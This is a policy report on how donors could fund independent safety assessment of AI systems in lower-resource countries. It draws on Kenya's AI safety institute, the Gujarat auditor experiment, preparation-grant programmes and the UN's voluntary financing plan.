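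In July 2025 the network tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Kenya built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated the data, graded results and helped to analyse the cybersecurity records. Among the institutes not leading the exercise, only Kenya's and France's contributed new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. The automated scoring agreed least with human graders in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyans were therefore well placed to spot errors in the scoring, but they did not control it.

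To find out whether poverty explained this, Adan and colleagues coded the part each of the ten member institutes played in each test, which gave them 29 records because the United States missed the third test. The institutes that led an exercise always ran models themselves. Australia ran its own tests twice, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so once each. Kenya and Canada never did, as far as the reports show. Canada is rich, so national income cannot be the whole explanation, and either country may have chosen its role. The sample is small here too, and seven of the 29 records are blank because the first report names only its three leaders.

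Repeating the second test would not require special access to a company's systems, because both models are open-weight. Kenya would need processors, as well as the prompts and scoring tools and the right to keep using them. The reports record no such right. A grant for computing power would therefore not be enough unless the network also agreed to hand over the materials that Kenya had helped to make.

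It is unclear whether Kenya's institute exists as a separate body. Segun, Adams and colleagues wrote in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute or office. Adan and colleagues credit Kenya's institute with a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but not with its own computing power. Adan and Wiaterek co-wrote both papers. The institute may have grown in the meantime, or it may have begun as a group of officials who used the title in international meetings. No founding law, staff list or budget appears to be public, and a donor should ask for all three before making a large grant.

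Kenya is still deciding who will govern AI. The Cabinet set up a standing committee on AI on 30 June 2026, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, No.4 of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would create an independent AI commissioner. The national AI policy was still a draft in September, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*.

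In the same month, Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). The agreement covers AI safety and evaluation, among many other subjects, and aims to strengthen Kenya's capacity to help evaluate new technologies. KBC's *Kenya, Anthropic advance responsible AI collaboration* mentions no sum of money or amount of computing power. Training from a frontier laboratory could be valuable, but the institute would then have learned some of its skills from a company whose models it may have to test.

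### When companies supply the resources

This dependence is common among test sets in African languages. Uhura tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with free credits from OpenAI, and several of its authors worked for OpenAI. AfroBench, which covers 64 languages, used credits from Google and OpenAI. IrokoBench combined five short-term sources of support, each with its own application.

Commercial research credits run out, and researchers have to apply again. Amazon's last twelve months, while OpenAI does not disclose how long its research access lasts. None of the commercial programmes that Adan and colleagues examined discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. By contrast, the Lacuna Fund, which makes charitable grants for data sets, requires open data and public results.

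All three teams published their work independently, and nothing suggests that a company suppressed a finding. But a team could avoid a hard test because it will need the same company's computing credits again next year. A fund can remove much of this pressure by paying for computing in cash, which is a small item in the chatbot budget. Cash helps less when an assessor tests a closed model, because the provider can still close the account and the assessor still sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

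How much that matters depends on the question. Adan and colleagues cite research finding that such outside access is insufficient for many rigorous audits. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the "black box" largely a myth, because the most informative evidence is usually what happened to the people a system scored or advised. For a deployed health service, an assessor would probably learn more from patients' records than from the model's parameters, but somebody has to release those records. When Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, it could not get access, and a larger budget would not have helped. It had to publish its methods and human-rights findings instead.

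### Four places to send the money

The developer is the cheapest organisation to fund for an assessment because it already has the model, knows how the system works, and can repeat a test with every update for as long as it stays in business. But the developer benefits from a favourable result. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an American response to this problem. Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency has reduced or waived civil penalties for violations that a firm finds in its own audit and reports voluntarily. A fund can't offer that incentive because it has no penalties to waive, so it should pay developers to find and fix faults but have someone else assess whether the product is safe.

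A private assessor costs more. It has less reason to favour the product, unless the developer chooses and pays it, in which case its next contract may depend on a favourable report. It also struggles to keep a team together while there is too little paid work. A university group can survive a gap between contracts if the university pays its salaries, but it may rely on volunteers, as SAfriSenti did, and a start-up cannot plan a release around volunteers.

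National institutes are the most likely to last, provided that the treasury pays for them, but they are expensive. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of the new safety institutes at 10 million dollars, with a few dozen staff, and object that their mandates cover frontier models but not systems already in use. A small institute for local systems would cost much less. It would have a conflict of interest, however, because the state often runs the systems that most need examining. Segun and colleagues report, for example, that Ugandan police say facial recognition helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists fear misuse. Staff who answer to the same government might find it hard to assess such a system and harder to publish the result.

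A regional centre would be more independent of any one government and could spread its costs, for example by maintaining one set of Kiswahili test questions for several countries. It would have trouble getting hospital records from states that are not obliged to share them, and it would depend on several governments or donors continuing to pay.

Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute, which has not yet been set up, and early-warning tests in more than 25 African languages. They found concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8 per cent of the African states with data, so at first many governments would have little of their own to contribute. The University of Cape Town's hub for AI safety research might host part of the work, but it has no known published assessment of a deployed system. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini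 launches standards centre* that the new centre aims to reduce African businesses' dependence on outside assessments, but it is too early to judge whether it will.

For most lower-resource countries, the best combination is probably a regional centre to maintain the tests, local assessors to carry them out, and smaller grants to developers for repairs. Kenya may be an exception. It already has trained people and a seat in the network, so processors and a few years of salaries could achieve more there than in a country starting from nothing.

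### Does demand create assessors?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard would start with the assessments, arguing from the history of other professions that capacity follows funded demand. American securities laws of the 1930s created the modern financial-audit industry. The World Bank's safeguard rules and the Equator Principles, under which banks have required environmental and social studies from borrowers since 2003, created a profession of assessors across the developing world.

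Adan and colleagues argue for funding the institution first, because project money can produce a good study but cannot keep a team together to follow a model through its updates. All twelve of their projects ran on time-limited grants, credits or joint exercises, and none is documented as having all three of these: its own computing power, a permanent team and a mandate of several years.

Neither side has the evidence to settle the matter. Twelve projects with temporary funding cannot show that permanent funding works better, because there is no permanently funded project to compare them with. The older professions developed under enforced rules, and legal demand for audits can go unmet. Galdon Clavell and Magaard themselves report that fewer than 5 per cent of the employers covered by New York's law on hiring software published the audit it requires. They also write that scattered funding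 prevented them from building the consistent auditing capacity they wanted in these regions and sometimes forced them to change their methods, which is close to what Adan and her co-authors would predict.

A fund could test the two views by guaranteeing to buy a fixed number of assessments each year in some countries and giving the same amount of money to an institution in others. Some years after the funding ended, it would count the local assessors still working and the systems they had retested after an update. If demand is enough, firms in the first group of countries should have found other customers. If it isn't, the orders will have gone to foreign firms or the local teams will have broken up. The EU's high-risk duties offer a rougher test. They should increase demand from exporters from December 2027, and observers could then see whether assessors appear in the exporters' own countries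 or only in Europe.

A long and reliable series of orders is a form of standing funding, so the two views are closer than they seem. At the 200 euros a day assumed earlier for a local assessor, a team of three costs 132,000 euros a year. Sixty-six assessments of ten days each would cover that. With only 20 orders, the team would earn 40,000 euros, and the fund would have to cover the other 92,000. The fund could start with a large basic grant and reduce it as orders grew. Some work will never attract a customer, such as maintaining shared test questions or checking a new base model before anyone has built on it. Adan and her co-authors are right about that work, and the basic grant should continue to pay for it.

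### The environmental auditors of Gujarat

Even a well-funded local team can write reports to please its clients. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from pollution auditing. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

From 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat, India, had to get a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom each plant chose and paid. In a later study of this system, plants in the comparison group that disclosed a payment reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, with three visits and laboratory tests, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. For the fees they received, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

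The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. The auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
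- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these readings fell just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the incentives explain the change better than differences in the auditors' character.

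Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties, including closure, for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because higher pay without checks leaves room for side payments, and checks do less good while a plant can still hire the most lenient auditor. Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits whom. Plants now pay a fixed fee. J-PAL gives no figures for false reporting under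 the statewide scheme.

### What a fund could copy

A fund could adopt the first two changes almost as they stand. It would keep a list of qualified assessors, draw one at random from those who speak the right languages, and pay a fixed fee that covers the work. A random draw achieves little in a country with only two suitable assessors, which is another reason for a regional list. The fee must at least cover the nurses' wages, because an assessor who offers to test the chatbot for less will probably not have anyone ask it the questions.

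Repeat checks would be cheap. A second round of the chatbot's tests would cost the 1,125 euros estimated earlier, so checking one system in five would add an average of 225 euros to each assessment. A university could do the checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, if it did not compete for the same contracts. The typical check in Gujarat came ten days after the audit. A chatbot can change completely in ten days, so the developer would have to keep a copy of the version the assessor tested.

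Paying for accuracy is harder, because two honest nurses may disagree about whether an answer is dangerous, whereas two honest laboratories should find similar amounts of a pollutant in the same water. In the network's test of agents, automated scorers disagreed with human graders in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the scoring model. A fund would first have to let several nurses grade the same answers and measure how often they differ. It could then withhold a bonus from an assessor whose grades differed from the check much more than the nurses' grades differed from each other. It should compare the grades answer by answer, because lenient and harsh errors can cancel out in an average.

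The fall in pollution is the result least certain to carry over to AI assessment. Gujarat had numerical limits and a regulator that could close a plant, yet roughly 30 per cent of the plants in the experiment filed no audit in a given year, and the new system did not significantly change that. Developers apply to a fund voluntarily, so those who expect a bad result can stay away. More honest reports would still help a hospital choose between chatbots, but they might not make the worst developers improve.

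A fund could test whether the result from Gujarat holds for its own grantees by assigning assessors to half of them, letting the other half choose their own, and repeating tests in both groups. If false reports were as common as in Gujarat and fell as sharply, 40 systems in each group would produce about twelve false reports where grantees chose their assessors and two where the fund assigned them, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

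## Preparation grants before implementation grants

A fund must choose projects before it can assign assessors, but many applicants will not yet know what they need. A preparation grant is a small initial grant that pays for diagnosing those needs and designing a project. If the plan is good enough, the fund can then give a larger implementation grant to carry it out. Funds for trade and climate projects have worked this way for years, though their records rarely show what happened to the plans they paid for.

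### What the first grant buys

A preparation grant can pay for a feasibility study, which assesses whether a proposed project would work and whether its benefits would justify its cost. The Standards and Trade Development Facility (STDF) helps poorer countries meet international rules on food safety and on animal and plant health. Its applicants can spend a preparation grant on a feasibility study, on tools for ranking their needs, or on writing a proposal for STDF or another donor.

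A readiness assessment looks at a whole country or organisation, whereas preparation concerns one project. A readiness assessment of Uganda, for example, might check whether it has a regulator, trained assessors and suitable data laws. Funds can easily confuse the two. The Green Climate Fund (GCF), which finances climate projects in developing countries, runs a readiness programme and a separate facility for project preparation. The GCF Independent Evaluation Unit's *Independent Evaluation of the GCF's Project Preparation Facility (PPF)* (2026) concludes that the GCF never specified in practice where one ended and the other began. Technical support and knowledge often failed to carry over between them.

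A preparation grant, unlike the first tranche of an approved grant, does not commit the fund to further payments. A start-up that receives the first 5,000 euros of a 20,000-euro grant can expect the rest unless something goes wrong. With a preparation grant, the fund can spend a small sum, discover that a project is hopeless, and refuse the larger grant without breaking a promise.

### From request to report

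The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement Facility (TFAF) helps countries carry out a treaty on simplifying customs procedures. Poorer members can list the measures they can implement only with outside help. According to TFAF's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), 94 of them had listed 1,159 such measures.

A country begins by sending TFAF an expression of interest, which TFAF circulates to donors that might take on the project. According to TFAF's *Grants* page, only countries that have failed to find support through the regular channels qualify for TFAF's own money. For the health chatbot, the expression of interest could be two pages stating what the chatbot does, who uses it and in which languages, which base model it runs on, and why the start-up can't pay for the work itself.

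An expert then diagnoses what is missing. In Angola, a preparation grant paid for a report on customs brokers, and the national committee used the findings to decide what to do next. For the chatbot, the expert might find that the team had tested it thoroughly in the first language but barely in the second.

The plan turns the diagnosis into tasks, costs and dates. For the start-up, this would be its safety plan with a budget. Independent reviewers then decide whether the plan deserves an implementation grant. They should not include anyone who wrote the plan or hopes to earn money from it. At TFAF, a selection committee makes this decision, and TFAF staff visit some applicants beforehand to judge whether the government really supports the project. In September 2025, the committee considered twelve applications and approved three preparation grants and four implementation grants, according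 to TFAF's *Grant Selection Committee approved 7 grants* (2025). One of the implementation grants gave Saint Vincent and the Grenadines $61,120 towards a $95,120 project to set up advance rulings, in which customs tells traders before a shipment how it will treat the goods.

Finally, the grantee reports what it did, what the work cost and what failed. A report on the chatbot would list the dangerous answers the testers found and show which ones the start-up had fixed.

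### How many plans became projects

When TFAF launched its grants in October 2018, it set limits of $30,000 for preparation and $200,000 for implementation. TFAF's (2025) application form keeps the $30,000 limit. STDF's grants are larger. It offers up to $1 million for a full project and, according to a fundsforNGOs notice of its 2026 call, up to $50,000 for preparation. The preparation limit has been flexible in the past, since STDF's *Project Preparation Grants* list includes a grant of $85,626 for a four-country project on cadmium in cocoa beans.

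| Fund | Size of preparation grants | Number of preparation grants | Known to have led to a funded project |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFAF | Up to $30,000 | 13 completed by the end of 2025 | At least 4 |
| STDF | Normally up to $50,000 | 85 contracted by about 2018 | Unclear |
| GCF | $612,000 on average | 118 approved by March 2026 | 61 |

TFAF's figure of four comes from comparing its lists. TFAF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records six approved implementation grants since 2018, all from 2025. Two of the six countries, Kenya and the Kyrgyz Republic, appear in TFAF's *Grants Tracker* with earlier preparation grants for the same treaty provisions. In Mongolia and Jamaica, the World Bank took up work that TFAF had paid to prepare, and an EU-funded project agreed to include the rest of Mongolia's. Madagascar would be a fifth case on a generous count, because its preparation grant covered all its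 outstanding needs and it later won an implementation grant for one of them, customs fees.

The true number may be higher, because TFAF says it cannot be certain whether the arrangements it helps countries make with other donors become projects. Fewer plans have been carried out than funded. TFAF describes results only for Jamaica, where they include a method for calculating border fees. The Kenyan and Kyrgyz projects were still in progress in June 2026, according to Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of trade facilitation agreement*. The other three implementation grants went to Sri Lanka, Niger and Saint Vincent. None of these countries appears on TFAF's lists of preparation grants, so a country can evidently write a fundable plan without a preparation grant.

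Nathan Associates' *External Evaluation of the Standards and Trade Development Facility (STDF)* counted 85 preparation grants since 2005 and 84 project grants since 2003. These totals don't show how many plans became projects, because some projects start without a preparation grant and STDF intends some of its plans for other donors. STDF has now funded more than 275 grants of both kinds, according to World Trade Scanner's *STDF Expands SPS Innovations to Boost Safe Trade and Food Security*, but that total doesn't show this either. Individual cases can be traced, however. In 2017, Mozambique and South Africa began spending $40,000 on preparing a project to keep fruit-growing areas free of fruit flies. Project Economics Consulting's *External Evaluation of the Standards and Trade Development Facility* (2024) includes a case study of what is evidently the full project, under the same reference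 number.

The GCF has the best figures. Its 118 preparation grants, excluding four it cancelled, are worth $72.3 million, and 61 of them (52 per cent) are linked to 59 approved projects. That is about $1.2 million in preparation money per approved project, a cost that should fall as the GCF decides on newer plans. But the GCF Independent Evaluation Unit did not try to establish what the grants had caused, so some of these projects might have been approved anyway. The GCF does not systematically track abandoned proposals, so the remaining 57 grants include an unknown mix of active and abandoned plans.

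In biosafety, the UN Environment Programme used money from the Global Environment Facility to help governments first draft national frameworks for regulating genetically modified organisms and then, in later projects, apply them. The same order would suit a government that wants an AI regulator, because inspectors need written rules to enforce. A start-up has no reason to wait for a national framework before testing its chatbot, so a fund should not require it to wait.

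### Oxford's four steps

The closest proposal for AI comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the AI Triad*, ask how low- and lower-middle-income countries could finance data, algorithms and computing power, the triad of the title. Their process has four steps:

1. A country team writes an investment case covering all three parts of the triad, with budgets, indicators and links to national priorities.
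2. A "parity board" and an independent scientific council review it for technical quality, ethics and the risk that a vendor or donor could capture the programme.
3. An approved case receives funding for about twelve months, to start the basic work and measure the starting point.
4. At month twelve, reviewers adjust the activities and indicators and decide whether to release more money.

None of the four steps is a preparation grant. The country receives its first tranche only after approval, so it has to write the investment case at its own expense. In its full report on climate projects, the GCF Independent Evaluation Unit says that many institutions lack the skills and money for such preparation, particularly in vulnerable places. A fund that used Oxford's design for lower-resource countries would need to pay for the first step.

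Velasco and her co-authors arrived at the design by reviewing funding in health, climate, infrastructure and technology and identifying features that seemed to accompany success. They then compared nine well-known funds, including the vaccine alliance Gavi, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the GCF and the UN Technology Bank. They chose funds with different sectors and mandates because a feature that recurs in very different funds is less likely to be specific to one field. They settled on five features: shared decision-making with independent review, local ownership, predictable funding, measured results and safeguards against misuse.

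A comparison like this can suggest good ideas, but it cannot show that they work. All nine are what the paper calls flagship funds, so a fund that had the same five features and collapsed would probably not have been selected, and neither would an obscure one that did well without them. The four steps draw on only two of the nine, Gavi and the Global Fund. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge these limits, describing their framework as "informed by analogical reasoning, not a validated model" and saying that its direct application to AI financing is untested.

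The framework also needs changes before it can be used for safety work. For the chatbot, "data" would mean test questions in both languages and records of real conversations. "Algorithms" would mean the adapted model and the repairs to it, and "computing power" would mean the rented processors for test runs. The people who write the questions and grade the answers fit none of these headings, although nearly all of the chatbot's budget pays for people's time. Velasco and her co-authors treat talent and governance as essential but leave them outside the financing framework.

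A safety fund would also need different indicators. The paper suggests measures such as the share of the workforce in AI jobs and hours of computing used, which would not show whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. The fund could instead record the percentage of dangerous answers in each language before and after repairs. It should also shorten the first stage, because after twelve months the start-up may have replaced its base model. Two or three months would be enough for a risk analysis, a safety plan and a trial with a few dozen questions.

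### When the extra stage saves money

Suppose 100 developers apply to a fund and 40 of their projects are viable, meaning they would achieve their purpose if funded. Preparation costs $30,000 per applicant and implementation costs $200,000. These amounts are TFAF's limits, and the other numbers are invented.

| Approach | Preparation | Implementation | Viable projects funded | Cost per viable project |
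|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund all 100 directly | $0 | $20 million | 40 | $500,000 |
| Prepare all 100, with a perfect review | $3 million | $8 million | 40 | $275,000 |
| Prepare all 100, with an imperfect review | $3 million | $9.6 million | 36 | $350,000 |

The imperfect review passes 36 of the 40 viable projects (90 per cent) and 12 of the 60 unviable ones (20 per cent). The fund then pays for 48 implementation grants, a quarter of which are wasted.

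To find out when preparation is worth paying for, let *p* be the share of applicants with viable projects, *c* the cost of preparing one applicant and *G* the implementation grant. Let *s* be the share of viable projects that pass the review and *f* the share of unviable projects that do.

Funding everyone directly costs *G* ÷ *p* per viable project. With a preparation stage, the fund spends *c* on each applicant, plus *G* on each one that passes. The share of all applicants that pass is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and the share that are viable and pass is *ps*. The cost per viable project is therefore:

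[*c* + *G*(*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)] ÷ *ps*

This is less than *G* ÷ *p* whenever

*c* ÷ *G* < (1 − *p*) × (*s* − *f*)

Preparation pays for itself when its cost, as a fraction of the implementation grant, is less than the share of unviable applicants multiplied by the reviewers' ability to tell good projects from bad. In the example, the cost fraction is 0.15 and the product is 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42, so preparation pays for itself. It would do so at any cost below $84,000 per applicant.

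With these grant sizes, a fund should skip the stage if more than about 79 per cent of its applicants are viable, because there would be too few unviable projects to screen out. It should also skip the stage if *s* and *f* are less than 25 percentage points apart. Reviewers who passed 90 per cent of viable projects and 70 per cent of unviable ones would make the programme cost more than funding every applicant.

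The imperfect review also turns away four good projects, so cost per viable project is not the only consideration. Funding every applicant would support those four too, at an extra cost of $7.4 million, or $1.85 million each. That might be worth paying for a system that could save many lives, but hardly for an ordinary chatbot.

The calculation also assumes that preparation only tests projects and doesn't improve them. If preparation made ten of the 60 unviable projects viable, the same review would pass 45 viable projects and ten unviable ones, and the cost per viable project would fall to about $311,000.

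A $30,000 preparation grant would exceed the chatbot's entire safety budget. Grants of that size suit a regional assessment centre, or a ministry that wants to test every health chatbot in the country. For the start-up alone, preparation would mean the risk analysis and the safety plan, which cost 2,500 euros and leave 20,354 euros for everything else. At the same rates of success and error as in the example, the fund could spend up to about 8,500 euros per applicant before the preparation stage cost more than it saved. After the 2,500 euros for the analysis and plan, about 6,000 euros would remain for reviewers and administration.

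A careless fund could easily use up that margin. TFAF's staff costs in 2025 were about 52 centimes for every Swiss franc of grant money it spent or committed, although the staff also ran training and advisory missions. An AI fund with hundreds of small applicants would need a much simpler process.

### Plans that nobody uses

A consultant can write a plan that satisfies the fund but means little to the people who have to carry it out. The GCF recently expanded its list of approved preparation firms from 8 to 32, yet a small number of them still appear to do most of the work. The GCF Independent Evaluation Unit says it is too early to see the full effect of the expansion. It attributes the pattern to experience, because firms that know what the GCF's reviewers expect have an advantage over newcomers, and that advantage grows with each contract. In AI, such firms might know the fund's forms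 well but have very little knowledge of the places their plans are for, such as clinics in Kampala.

Reliance on a few skilled writers also makes the review less useful. If the same firm polishes every application, good and bad projects look alike on paper, and *s* and *f* move closer together. STDF is exposed to this problem because it awards preparation grants mainly on how likely they are to produce a well-drafted proposal that could achieve lasting results. Reviewers of a chatbot would learn more from a small trial in which the start-up's own staff ran fifty questions in the second language and nurses graded the answers. The questions would remain useful even if the fund refused the implementation grant.

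Some plans on TFAF's list may also have gone unused because they covered too many provisions for a donor looking to fund one project. Namibia's preparation grant covered eleven treaty provisions in three months, Guyana's nine in two months, and Grenada's eight in about three. In its recent reports, TFAF names no project that grew out of any of these grants. Guyana and Grenada applied for implementation grants in 2024, but neither is among the six countries with approved grants, though another donor may have stepped in. The four preparation grants with a known successor covered between one and four provisions each. Thirteen cases are too few to prove anything, and some narrow plans also have no recorded successor.

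An external evaluation in 2022 recommended that TFAF adapt its preparation grants to donors' needs and put more resources into following up with donors. TFAF has since approved a grant for a project document meant for a particular donor. In Senegal, it invited TradeMark Africa, which was planning to start work there, to take part in the diagnostic study as experts. An AI fund could likewise involve the health ministry or hospital group that might later pay for a chatbot's upkeep, as long as that body had no vote in the review.

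### Plans overtaken by new models

The Kyrgyz Republic finished preparing its customs project in April 2022 and won an implementation grant in February 2025. The delay did little harm to the plan because the treaty provision it addressed stayed the same. A chatbot safety plan written in April 2022, however, would have predated the release of ChatGPT.

Delay can cancel the savings from screening. Suppose some of the 36 viable plans in the example go out of date before the money arrives, and the fund pays for them anyway. Once eleven are out of date, each remaining viable project costs $504,000, more than if the fund had paid everyone at the start.

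Velasco and colleagues warn that rigid long-term commitments can lock countries into approaches that become obsolete, and they propose regular reviews to change the activities and indicators. A plan for a chatbot can also stay useful longer if it fixes the tests and the conditions for stopping a release, which depend little on the base model, and leaves the choice of model open. Just before the implementation grant begins, the start-up could run a sample of the questions on the current version and correct the budget.

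Faster decisions would also help. The GCF Independent Evaluation Unit suggests that the GCF consider starting preparation support automatically once an applicant is eligible, subject to the GCF's priorities and budget. An AI fund could do the same for small implementation grants, for example by promising in advance to pay for any chatbot plan that passes the review and costs less than a set amount.

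### Applicants too weak to apply

Preparation grants are meant for organisations that can't yet write a good proposal, but applying for one takes some of the same skills. In 2024, TFAF received five preparation applications and put two on hold because they were incomplete. By elimination, the two seem to have come from Angola and Senegal, and both countries won grants in 2025. If a fund had rejected their incomplete applications instead, they might never have applied again.

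Small developers may be unable to meet application requirements that suit a ministry. STDF tells applicants to obtain letters of support from all relevant ministries, industry associations and private companies. A trade ministry can probably collect these in a few weeks, but a start-up with five employees may not get a reply. For the chatbot, a single letter from a clinic that uses it would be better evidence of demand. TFAF requires applicants to look for money elsewhere first, which would be a formality in AI safety because there are few other donors to ask.

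TFAF's main remedy is to have its staff help applicants. In 2025, they helped eleven countries prepare their application documents. TFAF has focused particularly on French-speaking and least developed countries, which it considers under-served. A regional centre could give developers the same help in their own languages, but a centre that does this should leave the funding decision to others.

The GCF Independent Evaluation Unit recommends separate routes for applicants with different capacities, projects and circumstances. It found that some applicants needed preparation money to qualify, while others used it to improve a proposal they could have submitted anyway. An AI fund could let a university group that has already tested an earlier version of its system apply directly for an implementation grant. A team that had never written a safety plan would get a local assessor for a week before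 having to submit a budget.

To find out whether any of these remedies worked, a fund would have to track what happened to the plans it paid for. Project Economics Consulting recommended that STDF set a target for preparation grants that lead to outside finance. A fund could easily meet such a target by preparing only projects that donors already like. The target also wouldn't provide data on the good projects that reviewers reject, which are needed to calculate *s*. The rigorous solution would be to fund some rejected applicants at random and see how they did. But in the example, only four of the 52 rejected projects are viable, so five random grants, costing $1 million, would most likely miss all four. Phoning every rejected applicant a year later would cost far less and would at least show which ones had gone ahead with other money.

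## Voluntary contributions and how far they can be relied on

Most of the money donors have offered for AI in lower-resource countries is voluntary, so they can reduce, delay or stop it. A single test of a chatbot could survive an interruption in funding, but a regional team of three assessors probably could not, because it has to pay salaries every month. Such a team costs 132,000 euros a year at the wages assumed earlier.

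### Kinds of contribution

An assessed contribution is a payment that members of an organisation owe under a fixed scale, usually based on national income. The UN funds its regular budget this way. With a voluntary contribution, the donor decides whether to give and how much.

A donor can earmark its contribution, restricting the money to a named country, theme or project. If a fund receives $10 million and one donor has reserved $8 million of it for health chatbots in Kiswahili, the other $2 million has to pay for the fund's staff and for every other language and product. Earmarking can attract donors who would otherwise give nothing, such as a health ministry that may spend its budget only on health, but it leaves the fund less free to follow its own priorities.

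A matched contribution depends on what others give. A foundation might announce that it will give a dollar for every dollar that governments pay in, up to $5 million. If governments pay $2 million, the foundation owes $2 million rather than the announced maximum.

In-kind contributions are goods or services, such as processor time, access to a model or the loan of an engineer. Companies usually value them at list price, which may be well above what they cost to provide. They also cover only some expenses. Computing accounts for 500 of the 22,854 euros in the health chatbot's budget, so unlimited free credits would reduce the start-up's expenses by about 2 per cent.

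Donors usually announce a pledge, then sign an agreement, then pay, often in instalments. Many large funds collect pledges in replenishment rounds. Every few years, the fund presents a budget for the next period and donors announce together what they will give. This lets the fund plan further ahead, which matters because predictable money is one of the five features in the Oxford framework described earlier. But many legislatures approve spending one year at a time, and a new government may not want to honour its predecessor's pledge.

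### The UN's financing plan

The most developed official plan for using voluntary money in this field is the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by Secretary-General António Guterres with the document number A/79/966. It divides countries into five tiers of AI maturity:

- Tier 0, "AI nascent": few experts, unreliable electricity and internet, and usually no national AI strategy.
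- Tier 1, "AI experimenters": basic computing in universities or public agencies, and pilot projects in fields such as health and farming.
- Tier 2, "AI ready": medium-sized computing centres, stronger university courses and some start-ups.
- Tier 3, "AI-enabled": widespread use of AI, a skilled workforce and access to advanced cloud computing.
- Tier 4, "AI developers": the ability to train large models at home.

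Private investors expect a return, which they are unlikely to get in tiers 0 and 1. Guterres therefore proposes a Global Fund for AI that would give grants, mainly in those two tiers. It would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and take a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Governments and foundations would provide its core funding.

The sum is small for the number of countries it would serve. The fund would mostly support least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states, and the UN counts 92 members in these categories. An equal split would give each country about $11 million to $33 million for the whole period. If the average AI safety institute's budget of $10 million is an annual figure, running one for four years would cost $40 million. The fund could give each country more by choosing fewer countries.

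Guterres lists other sources in case governments and foundations don't give enough. Large technology platforms could donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of "relevant technology transactions", and cryptocurrency and other digital asset exchanges could make similar donations. Development banks could also provide loans.

Bonds would let the fund spend future donations now. Suppose a donor makes a binding promise of $10 million a year for ten years. At 4 per cent interest, investors would give the fund about $81 million today for the right to those payments, and the other $19 million would go to them as interest. Guterres considers bonds particularly suitable for data centres, which need a lot of money at the start. They suit assessment less well, because assessors' salaries and tests for new models are continuing expenses, and a fund that had already spent ten years of donations would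 have nothing left for them.

In a debt swap, a creditor cancels part of what a country owes, and the country spends an equivalent amount on AI capacity. This helps a government that would otherwise have repaid the debt, but one about to default gains much less, because it commits to spending money it might never have repaid. Guterres suggests computing infrastructure, trained AI professionals and national strategies as milestones for such swaps.

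He also proposes a service that would match companies' in-kind offers with countries' requests. Companies would supply computing credits or training at a reduced price in return for access to new markets and a chance to recruit skilled people there. Recipients would have to request the help, and it would have to fit their national strategies. Even so, this is closer to a commercial exchange than a gift, and it carries the risk of dependence described earlier.

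### Little of it is for testing

The plan contains almost nothing about finding out whether a particular AI system is safe. As the United Nations report describes the five tiers, a country could move through all of them without being able to test an AI system's safety. The fund would pay for a minimum capacity consisting of skills, computing power, data, models, a national strategy and international cooperation.

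The word "assessment" appears often, but usually refers to a country's readiness for AI or to the merits of a funding proposal. The nearest thing to safety assessment is a German training programme for officials, which covers tools for judging an algorithm's likely effects. Guterres cites it as an example of useful non-financial help. He also says the minimum capacity should help regulators write rules and support "safe experimentation", but does not say who would check the results.

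Governments' priorities may explain the omission. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The two aims overlap, since training safety assessors also adds skilled workers, but a minister choosing between a computing centre and a testing team will probably pick the computing centre.

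The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, also treats the Global Fund and the testing of AI systems separately. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asks for the fund as a way to finance AI infrastructure. Elsewhere, the statement calls for institutions that can "test, evaluate and verify AI systems", but it does not link them to the fund.

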